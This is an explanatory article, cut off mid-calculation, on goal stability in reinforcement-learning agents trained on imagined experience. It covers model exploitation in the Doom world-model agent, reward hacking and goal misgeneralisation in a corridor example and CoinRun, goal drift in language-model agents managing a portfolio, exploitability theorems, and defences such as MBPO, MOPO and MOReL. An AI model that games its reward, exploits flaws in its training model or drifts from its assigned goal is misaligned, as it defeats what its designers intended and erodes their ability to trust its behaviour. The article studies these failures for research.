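# Goal stability in agents that learn from their own simulated experience

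## What it means for an agent to learn from imagined experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The system that learns is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. Trial and error in a real environment is slow, and with a physical robot it is also expensive and sometimes dangerous. Many agents therefore get much of their practice from experience they generate themselves, whether inside a learned simulation, in games against their own copies, or on exercises that a language model writes for its own training.

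Simulated practice is easy to generate, but it removes part of the check that real experience provides. An agent may become very good at acting in an inaccurate simulation, or end up pursuing something nobody intended. These failures can look identical from outside but need different remedies, so the terms for them should be fairly exact.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office corridor ten tiles long. It starts each trip on tile 1 holding a parcel, and a tray stands on tile 10. At every step the robot observes the *state* (its own tile, the tray's position, and whether it still holds the parcel) and takes an *action*. It can roll to the next tile, roll through a doorway, or release the parcel. When a scale in the tray detects a weight, it sends a *reward* of 1 and the trip ends. All other steps earn 0. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*,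 usually a neural network.

Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the total reward of a trip with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that rolls forward nine times and then releases the parcel earns its reward on the tenth action, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it takes ten extra steps, the return falls to about 0.14. The agent takes into account roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, a quantity called the *effective horizon*. The horizon is 10 steps here and would be 100 if γ were 0.99.

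A *value function* estimates the return still to come from a given state. For a robot that still holds its parcel, tile 10 has a value of 1, tile 9 a value of 0.9 and tile 1 a value of 0.39. The robot gets no reward for rolling onto tile 9, even though it is a good place to be. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction between reward, an immediate measure of performance, and value, a long-run measure. Many algorithms centre on estimating values, because with a good estimate the agent can judge whether a step helped without waiting for a parcel to land in a tray.

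### Practice inside a model

A *model-free* agent learns its policy directly from real steps. A *model-based* agent also learns a *world model*, a predictor of the next state and reward given the current state and an action. It can then train in a loop:

1. Act in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Fit the world model to the records.
3. Start from a recorded state and alternate: the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, the policy picks again. The outcome is an *imagined rollout*.
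4. Improve the policy and the value function on many such rollouts.
5. Go back to step 1 with the better policy, or stop.

Step 5 matters because a changed policy visits different states, and fresh real data exposes the model's mistakes in those states. Some agents never collect fresh data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trained an agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone.

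The loop goes back to Dyna, an architecture that the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. In its Dyna-Q version the agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its estimate of the return from taking that action there. After every step it moves the number towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

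Here V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′, and β sets the size of the correction. The agent applies the same formula to real and imagined steps. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (2012) describes the agent as processing imaginary transitions "as if they had actually occurred". Treating both kinds of step alike makes the method fast but also causes its main weakness.

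Imagined experience clearly sped up learning even in early experiments. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton ran Dyna agents in a maze of six by nine squares. Without imagined steps, each trip to the goal extended the learned route by only one step, backwards from the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent usually followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

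Sutton then changed the maze partway through training. When a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps, the Dyna-Q agents took about 800 steps to find the longer way round, while an older variant stopped earning reward. In another run, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and only the agent that received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried lately found it. The others kept to the long route because their models still had a wall where the shortcut was, and their simulated practice gave them no reason to look there. So an agent that keeps acting in the real world tends to correct errors that make a route look too good, but errors that make a route look too bad can last indefinitely.

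The original Dyna algorithm simulated one step at a time from states the agent had recently visited. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018) reports little benefit from rollouts this short, even when the model is accurate, and recommends longer ones, which reach unfamiliar situations. However, errors can accumulate over longer rollouts. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a ten-step rollout is entirely correct about 90% of the time and a hundred-step rollout about 37% of the time.

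### Where a goal can sit

"The robot's goal" could mean at least five things:

- the designer's intention, that parcels end up in the tray;
- the reward as programmed, a signal from the scale;
- the learned *reward model*, which predicts that signal during imagined rollouts, where no real scale exists;
- the value function, which rates states by the return that should follow;
- the goal that best explains what the policy does.

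An observer has to infer an agent's goal, but the inference can be tested. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached each one first. If an agent has something like a stable goal, one score per object should predict its choices, with the probability of choosing A over B rising with the difference between their scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the rest, although nothing in training had required consistent choices between two objects.

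With these five places in view, each failure has a definition in terms of what comes apart.

| Failure | What comes apart |
|---|---|
| Model exploitation | The ranking of behaviours in the world model and their ranking in reality |
| Reward hacking | The designer's intention and the reward used in training |
| Goal misgeneralisation | In new conditions, the intended goal and the goal that explains the agent's still competent behaviour |
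| Goal drift | The goal that explains the agent's behaviour earlier and the one that explains it later |
| Failure of skill | No goals: the agent simply does not act effectively |

### Five ways to lose a parcel

**Model exploitation.** A fire door on tile 3 opens onto a passage that leads straight to the tray. The door is normally shut, but it was open the week the engineers collected their data, so the world model predicts a clear way through. In imagination, the robot needs two moves to reach the door, one to pass through it and one to release the parcel, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the corridor route. The robot therefore learns to use the door, and on an ordinary day it pushes against the closed door and earns nothing.

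The robot's goal has not changed. The programmed reward is right, the reward model correctly predicts that a parcel in the tray earns 1, and the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to deliver a parcel through an open door. If the engineers correct the prediction about the door and repeat the training with the same reward, the robot takes the corridor. Nor does the robot need to intend to cheat, because training selects whatever scores highest in the model, and a route can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it.

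**Reward hacking.** Suppose instead that the world model is perfect but the scale is crude. A robot that rolls onto tile 10 at full speed jolts the tray, and the scale registers a weight. The trip ends with the parcel still in the gripper. The reward arrives on the ninth action instead of the tenth, which raises the return from 0.39 to 0.43. A more accurate model would not prevent this, since the jolt really earns the reward.

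**Goal misgeneralisation.** Now the scale works, and someone moves the tray to tile 6. The robot rolls past it to tile 10 and releases the parcel onto the floor. On every training trip, "go to the tray" and "go to tile 10" had earned the same reward, so training did not favour either goal. The programmed reward helps distinguish this case from the previous one, because a robot that hacks its reward scores well on it, while this robot scores zero.

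**Failure of skill.** The office lays a thick carpet, the wheels slip, and the robot shuffles between tiles 4 and 5. It also scores zero, but no goal explains its movements. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) turned this contrast into a formal test. They compared the probability of a path if a goal-seeking agent produced it with its probability if a "device", a fixed rule with no goal, produced it. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new conditions and its paths fit a goal-seeking agent better than a device. In a grid world, the test gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent produced the paths that headed competently to the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that broke down into random moves. The calculation needs a list of candidate goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues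 concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

**Goal drift** can be detected only by comparing an agent's behaviour at different times. Suppose that in January the robot delivers parcels to the tray wherever it stands. The robot then keeps training on its own imagined rollouts, nearly all of which have the tray on tile 10, and by June it rolls past a tray on tile 6. Someone who saw only the June robot would correctly diagnose goal misgeneralisation, but would need the January record on the same layout to detect the drift.

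Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio under a written goal, such as minimising emissions, while emails and news articles pressured them to pursue a competing one, such as profit. Their main drift score is the share of the budget spent on stocks matching the original goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

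An agent's goals can drift during use, while its network stays fixed, or during training, which changes the network. We can infer little about one kind of drift from evidence about the other. Brown and Young found that retraining an agent on a new goal may not remove the old one. When they trained an agent to reach one object and then retrained it to reach another, the features of the first object kept part of their value for the agent, even where the second task never rewarded them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new object's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

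The categories can overlap when an agent trains in imagination, because its reward model is also a learned predictor. If the tray has always stood on tile 10, the reward model may learn to predict a reward for any parcel released there. Once the tray moves, the reward model credits the wrong behaviour in each imagined rollout. This could be called a wrong model of the world or a wrong goal, but it is more useful to name the faulty component. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when an agent plans with a learned model and its reward model has a systematic bias, better predictions of movement can worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

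### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still ran and dodged well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, though they missed it somewhat less often than an agent blind to coins would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

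Langosco and colleagues also found that the value function had learned a different wrong goal from the policy. Across 950 images from the game, its output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The value function's output was highest just in front of the wall, so a policy consistent with it would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

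*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another case in which, as in CoinRun, the reward was correct throughout. An agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent still followed it, skilfully avoiding obstacles while it kept losing reward.

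*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a small share of varied levels can make such a difference. A training level is *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there reduces reward, and α is the share of such levels. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it can settle on that policy. In the corridor, moving the tray on 1% of trips may achieve nothing if training stops 2% short of the optimum. This proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

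Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. An agent that ignores the tray then keeps getting levels with trays in unusual places. In their grid-world experiments, training methods of this type resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly drawn levels, though not in every case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could supply such levels, but they assume that the reward signal in those levels is reliable. A reward model trained only on examples with the tray on tile 10 may not give reliable rewards when the tray is elsewhere.

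The CoinRun agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a model-free method. They practised in the actual game, without a world model or a learned reward model, so the experiment does not show what happens to an agent trained in imagination. Nobody appears to have published the same test on agents trained that way. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) tried world-model agents on unfamiliar CoinRun levels, but these were harder versions of the game, so the test measured skill rather than which goal the agents had learned. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, studies agents that set themselves targets while planning and sometimes imagine targets they cannot reach. It argues that a component which rejects bad targets would also reduce goal misgeneralisation. This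 is plausible, but the mechanism differs from the one in the coin-and-wall case.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train a world-model agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then move the coin. They would separately record what reward the model predicts at the coin, where the value function peaks and where the agent goes. The policy and the value function disagreed in the model-free case, so there is no strong reason to expect the reward model, value function and policy to agree here.

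## The Doom agent that cheated inside its own world model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports a real example like the invented one about the fire door in the corridor. Its agent learned to play a version of the shooting game Doom without practising in the game itself. The agent stands on one side of a room while monsters on the other side shoot fireballs at it. It can move left, move right or stay where it is, and it earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 games in a row.

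### A game made of predictions

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. They then built the agent from three parts, the first two of which make up the world model.

- The *encoder* compresses each frame, an image of 64 by 64 pixels, into a code of 64 numbers. Its training reduces the difference between the original frame and a copy that a decoder redraws from the code. Encoder and decoder together have about 4.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.
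- The *predictor* is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, with about 1.7 million parameters. Given the current code, the action and its memory, it outputs a probability distribution over the next code and the probability that the agent dies in the next frame.
- The *controller* is the policy, and it has only 1,088 parameters. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers in the code and 1,024 numbers from the predictor's memory by a weight, and adds up the results. The size of the sum decides between left, right and staying put.

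The predictor can replace the game. At each step the program samples a code from the predicted distribution, the controller chooses an action, and the predictor produces the next distribution. The program doesn't need to render any images. The imagined game ends when the predicted probability of death passes 50%.

Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy to find good weights for the controller. In each generation, 64 variants of the controller each played 16 imagined games, and the search moved towards the weights that kept the agent alive longest. The search did not use the real game, so nothing could correct the predictor's mistakes.

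### Fireballs that never formed

In early experiments, the search produced a controller that moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs during some imagined games. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear, though no moves in the real game have either effect.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why a search can find moves like these so easily. The predictor was trained on random play, so a policy that moves in a consistent pattern can reach situations unlike any in the recordings, where the predictions may be badly wrong. The controller also gets 1,024 of its 1,088 inputs from the predictor's memory, which is a bit like giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

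The rule for dying looks like another weak point. The simulated agent dies only when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%, so a controller that kept it at 49% in every frame would never die in the simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber chose this cutoff because it was more stable than drawing each death at random. The vanishing fireballs can be explained without it.

This was model exploitation, not reward hacking or a change of goal. The agent was rewarded for survival, as the designers intended, and its controller would have been excellent if fireballs in the actual game behaved as they did in the world model.

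### Turning up the temperature

To counter the cheating, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game less predictable. The predictor describes the next code as a mixture of five bell curves, which lets it represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster shooting or not shooting. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how the program draws from this mixture. At τ = 1 it follows the predicted probabilities. Raising τ gives unlikely outcomes more weight, and lowering it gives them less.

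Suppose the predictor gives a 5% probability that a monster shoots and a 95% probability that it doesn't. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The chance of a shot rises to about 7% at τ = 1.15 and falls below one in a trillion at τ = 0.1.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested each one in 100 real games. The figures are the average number of steps survived, with the spread between games.

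| Temperature τ | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, τ = 0.1, the controller scored almost perfectly in its world model but no better than random movement in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the imagined monsters fail to shoot at this temperature whatever the agent does, so nearly every controller gets a perfect score and the search has nothing to select for. The high score therefore probably did not come from cheating, since moves that extinguish fireballs can only help if the model produces fireballs.

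Between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1.15, the imagined score fell by more than half while the real score rose more than fivefold, well above 820, the top score on a public leaderboard at the time. At τ = 1.30, the imagined game was too hard for the controller to learn from well, so its real score dropped, though its performance also became more consistent.

The best controller succeeded in the real game even though its world model could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. So an agent can learn a useful policy from a model that is wrong about a lot. But this controller could not have been identified from the imagined scores, which were highest at τ = 0.1, where the real score was lowest. Choosing the right temperature therefore required playing the real game, even though the controller was trained without it.

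### Why an exploit almost always exists

A higher temperature makes exploits harder to find. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it is essentially impossible for even a very good model to have no exploits, unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does.

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

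J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the corridor, the model correctly predicts that the long route earns 0.39, but it predicts 0.73 for the fire-door route, which actually earns 0. This pair of policies is enough to make the model exploitable, because the definition depends on whether the model ranks policies in the right order. A model that predicted exactly half of every true return would be very inaccurate but not exploitable, since its ranking would still be correct.

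The theorem excludes models in which every policy earns the same reward (the Doom model at τ = 0.1 comes close) and models that rank all policies correctly. Every other model is exploitable if the agent can choose among all policies, including those that choose actions probabilistically.

1. Describe a policy by the probability of each action in each state, and picture these probabilities as dials. J and Ĵ both change smoothly as the dials turn. In fact each is a ratio of two polynomials.
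2. At any setting of the dials, J has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Ĵ has its own gradient.
3. Suppose the two gradients point in different directions. Scale both to length 1 and subtract the gradient of Ĵ from the gradient of J. A small move in the resulting direction raises J and lowers Ĵ.
4. Make one policy by taking a small step in this direction and another by taking a small step the opposite way. The first policy is better in reality and the second is better in the model.
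5. The only way out is for the gradients to point the same way at every setting. If they do so throughout even a small region, they must do so everywhere, much as two polynomials that match along a short interval match along their whole length. The model then ranks all policies correctly, which is the case already set aside.

Some exploitable pairs consist of competent policies that training might produce. The argument requires only that each dial can be turned slightly. This is possible within the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, because a small enough turn barely changes the return. It is also possible within the set of nearly deterministic policies.

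How much this matters depends on whether "near-optimal" is measured in reality or in the model. If two policies are both within 0.01 of the best return in reality, picking the wrong one loses at most 0.01 in real return. That limit doesn't apply when they are within 0.01 of the best return in the model, which is worrying because training selects policies by their return in the model.

### The earlier theorem about rewards

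The definition adapts one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and a proxy (the imperfect reward used in training) *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot should prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom produces no such reversal if the robot always cleans the same rooms, but it can if the robot randomises. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen always scores only 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5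 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When all policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. In their proof, they write a policy's return as the sum of each reward times the (discounted) number of times the policy collects it. In a fixed world these counts depend only on the policy, so the return is linear in the rewards. Changing the world model changes the counts, so the proof no longer applies. The gradient argument doesn't need linearity, and their theorem follows from it as a special case.

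*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that for every exploitable pair of policies, there is a wrong reward that would produce the same mistaken preference in a correct model. In the corridor, this reward would reward the robot for being where the fire-door route takes it and penalize it for being where the long route takes it. An engineer who sees the robot push against the closed door therefore can't tell from that choice alone whether to fix the model or the reward. However, a wrong model can't reproduce every mistaken preference that a wrong reward can cause. For example, if one reward favors pressing a left button in every state and another favors pressing a right button, no error about what happens next could reverse the robot's preference.

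The two problems also differ when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that neither scores all the policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does (the later work adds a small missing condition). World models have no matching guarantee, but the counterexample that proves this is harmless. It has three policies, of which one earns the full reward at every step and another earns nothing, and every possible world model ranks the three correctly. The counterexample therefore does not show that finite lists are dangerous.

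*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition of an unhackable reward is far too restrictive, and that a useful definition needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. The same objection applies to the exploitability theorem, because the two policies in step 4 might differ by only a millionth of a point.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

To deal with size, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if two policies come out in opposite orders and both gaps, the one in reality and the one in the model, exceed ε. Let δ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probability it gives to any set of next states and the true probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, no inversion larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

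H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The formula follows from the simulation lemma, a known result that limits the difference between any policy's return in the model and in reality to B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h is the effective horizon. Both gaps can exceed ε only if the two policies' errors add up to more than 2ε, which means at least one error must exceed ε. That is impossible when B is no larger than ε, so setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

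If δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. Button A never breaks it, and button B has a 1% chance of breaking it at each press, but the model swaps the two buttons. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A is actually worth 11 and always pressing B is worth 10. The model reverses these values, so the inversion is exactly 1, the most that the formula permits.

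If γ is instead 0.997, the effective horizon is about 333. In the same machine, button A is now worth 333 and button B 77, so the same 1% error can reduce the return by 256 points. If the designer will tolerate an inversion of up to a tenth of the maximum return, or about 33 points, δ must be below about 0.00033. This means the model's error in the probability of what happens next can be at most about one in 3,000 for any state and action.

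Few learned models could meet this standard, but failing it does not make a model dangerous, because the formula describes the worst case. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, the largest inversions for two inaccurate models were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. A third model, which blended the true probabilities with uniform noise, still ranked all the policies correctly, though the example considered only policies with one adjustable parameter. A single badly predicted state also sets δ for the whole model, even if the agent never visits that state. The closed fire door makes δ equal to 1, which reduces H to 1 + ε and makes the guarantee almost worthless.

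The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not strictly cover the Doom agent, whose codes can vary continuously. They also assume that the reward is given and correct in both worlds, so they do not cover errors in a learned reward model.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that many reversals are harmless, since an agent is unlikely to stumble on complicated behaviour that would work very well in reality but scores badly in training. Only experiments can show whether training finds a harmful reversal. The Doom controller shows that a fairly simple search can find one, at least when no real data interrupts it.

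### Short rollouts

Errors build up over long rollouts, so one defence is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which starts each imagined rollout from a state the agent has really visited and runs the current policy in the model for only a few steps. The agent also keeps collecting real data, which it uses to retrain several models, each separately.

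Janner and colleagues derived a lower limit on the real return for each rollout length k. This limit was highest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The derivation assumed that the model's errors grow quickly as the policy changes. When they measured this growth, they found that models trained on more data also predicted better for nearby policies. When they put an estimate of the measured growth into the formula, a short rollout became worthwhile if the model was accurate enough.

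They tested several rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Imagined and real returns were highly correlated on Hopper, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO matched the performance of a leading model-free method with a tenth of the real steps.

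So on these tasks model exploitation was largely avoidable, whatever the theorem allows in the worst case. But short rollouts don't bring the agent inside the safe horizon, because that limit applies to the effective horizon, not the number of steps in a rollout. An agent that ignored everything after a very short rollout would become short-sighted, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows for the extreme case. MBPO avoids this because its value function estimates rewards beyond the end of the rollout, but that function is also trained on imagined steps.

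In the fire door example, a single imagined step is enough to take the robot from tile 3 through the door, and the value function can then credit the door with the value of the passage behind it. Later updates pass that credit back to tiles 2 and 1. An MBPO-style robot recovers because it then drives to the real door, finds it closed and adds this to its data. The method therefore assumes that such mistakes do no serious harm, and that the model is accurate for a few steps around the states the agent has visited. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) relaxes the second assumption by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

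### Pessimism about the unknown

An agent that learns only from recordings cannot go and check the door. The usual defence in this setting is to make the model pessimistic wherever it may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r for taking action a in state s with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough, then every policy earns at least as much in reality as in the penalised model.

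This protection differs from the kind the exploitability theorem rules out. A pessimistic model can still rank many pairs of policies wrongly, but a policy that scores well in it is guaranteed a minimum score in reality. That guarantee is arguably more useful than correct rankings to someone about to deploy a robot. The Doom model at τ = 1.15 also gave a score below the real one, but without any guarantee.

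Nobody can compute such a u without knowing the true world, so in practice Yu and colleagues train several models, each of which predicts a range for the next state, and use the widest range as u. They concede that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose λ by hand. They compared MOPO with MBPO on twelve sets of recordings of simulated robots. MOPO had the higher average score on eleven, sometimes by a wide margin. On the twelfth, a set of Hopper recordings that included expert behaviour, MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and copying the recorded behaviour scored 112.

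The penalty made the greatest difference on a task that required new behaviour. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead to train policies to run at a 30-degree angle. MBPO earned an average return of 14 and MOPO earned 2,531, while the best run in the recordings would have earned 2,312.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It trains four models and measures the largest disagreement between any two of them. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the imagined rollout moves permanently to a HALT state with a large penalty. The agent therefore cannot pass through a doubtful region to reach a reward beyond it, which MOPO allows if the reward is high enough.

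Kidambi and colleagues also ran the same training without this safeguard. In three of four simulated robots, the real return could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests that the policy had begun exploiting the model. With the safeguard, learning was steady, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real return. On a shared benchmark where an expert scores about 100, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, although MOPO did better on several individual datasets.

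MOReL's guarantee assumes a known reward and a detector that never labels a badly predicted state as known. MOReL's performance also depends on which states the recordings cover. If the best policy soon enters unknown states, MOReL may fall far short of it, and Kidambi and colleagues proved that in the worst case no method limited to the same recordings can do much better. MOReL reached a return of 3,642 with recordings from a partly trained Hopper policy, but 2,354 with the same amount of data from random movement.

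Both methods are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents them as standard defences for agents that learn from recordings, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to real robots. Their drawback is the kind of error that lasted longest in Sutton's maze, where the model had a wall in place of a real shortcut. A pessimistic model deliberately adds such walls, and an agent without fresh data cannot find out which are real.

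Pessimism would not necessarily have helped with the fire door either. Models trained only on recordings from the week when it was open would all predict, with low uncertainty, that the way was clear, so MOPO would apply little or no penalty and MOReL would label the door as known. Uncertainty estimates can help detect situations that are missing from the data, but not changes to situations that the data already covers thoroughly. To detect that the door had closed, the robot would need new recordings of it.

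## Dreamer: agents trained on predicted rewards

In the imagined Doom game, the reward was simply one point for every step before the predicted death, but most tasks need a learned reward model, like the one that replaces the tray's scale when the delivery robot practises in imagination. The best-known agents that learn this way are the Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and co-workers have developed since 2019. In the first three generations, the policy learns only from predicted rewards.

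### Predicting with and without observations

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. Its world model is a *recurrent state-space model*, which represents a situation in two parts: a memory h of what has happened so far, and a compact code z for what is happening now. Each time step works like this:

1. The model updates its memory from the previous memory, code and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
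2. If an observation is available, such as a camera image, an encoder combines it with the memory to produce the code zₜ.
3. If there is no observation, a *dynamics predictor* guesses the code from the memory alone.
4. From the memory and the code, a *reward head* predicts the reward, another head predicts whether the episode continues, and a decoder redraws the observation.

The model trains on real recordings, so it can compare the encoder's code with the dynamics predictor's. Training reduces the KL divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This mainly trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, but it also trains the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, to produce codes that are easier to predict. The easiest code to predict would be one that never changes. To keep the encoder from producing such a code, training stops reducing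 the divergence once it is small, and the model must also reconstruct observations from the code.

When its camera is on, the delivery robot can notice that its wheels have slipped and correct the code. All imagined practice happens with the camera off, so "tile 4, rolled forward" leads to the code for tile 5 whether or not the wheels would have slipped.

### From predicted rewards to actions

Two more networks, the *actor* (the policy) and the *critic* (the value function), learn from the imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state that the encoder inferred from stored real experience and runs for 16 steps (15 in the first Dreamer).

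DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. The worst-case guarantee for planning allows a horizon that long only if the model is extremely accurate. If rewards arrive at a constant rate, less than 5% of the return falls within the 16 imagined steps, and the critic estimates the rest.

The agent could trust the reward head for all 16 steps before turning to the critic, or for only one. The *λ-return* blends these options. *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which reuses DreamerV3's actor and critic, gives a formula that comes to this as long as the episode continues:

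Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and v(sₜ₊₁) is the critic's value for the next state. At the end of the rollout, the critic's value replaces the missing Rₜ₊₁. When λ is 0, Rₜ uses one predicted reward and then the critic's value, and when λ is 1, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout.

Training moves the critic's estimate v(sₜ) towards Rₜ. It also makes the actor more likely to repeat an action if Rₜ was higher than v(sₜ), and less likely if it was lower. The difference, Rₜ − v(sₜ), is called the *advantage*.

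### How one wrong reward spreads

Suppose a side room opens off tile 5 of the corridor, with a shelf at the back that looks slightly like the tray. Rolling up to the shelf earns no reward, but the reward head predicts 0.6. The robot, still holding its parcel, imagines three steps from tile 4: to tile 5, into the side room and up to the shelf.

Assume that the critic is still correct. With γ = 0.9, tile 4 is worth 0.53 and tile 5 is worth 0.59. The side room is one step further from the tray than tile 5, so it is worth 0.53, and the shelf is worth 0.48. To keep the arithmetic simple, let λ be 0.5. The calculation runs backwards from the last step:

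- R₃ = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 1.03
- R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 1.03) = 0.70
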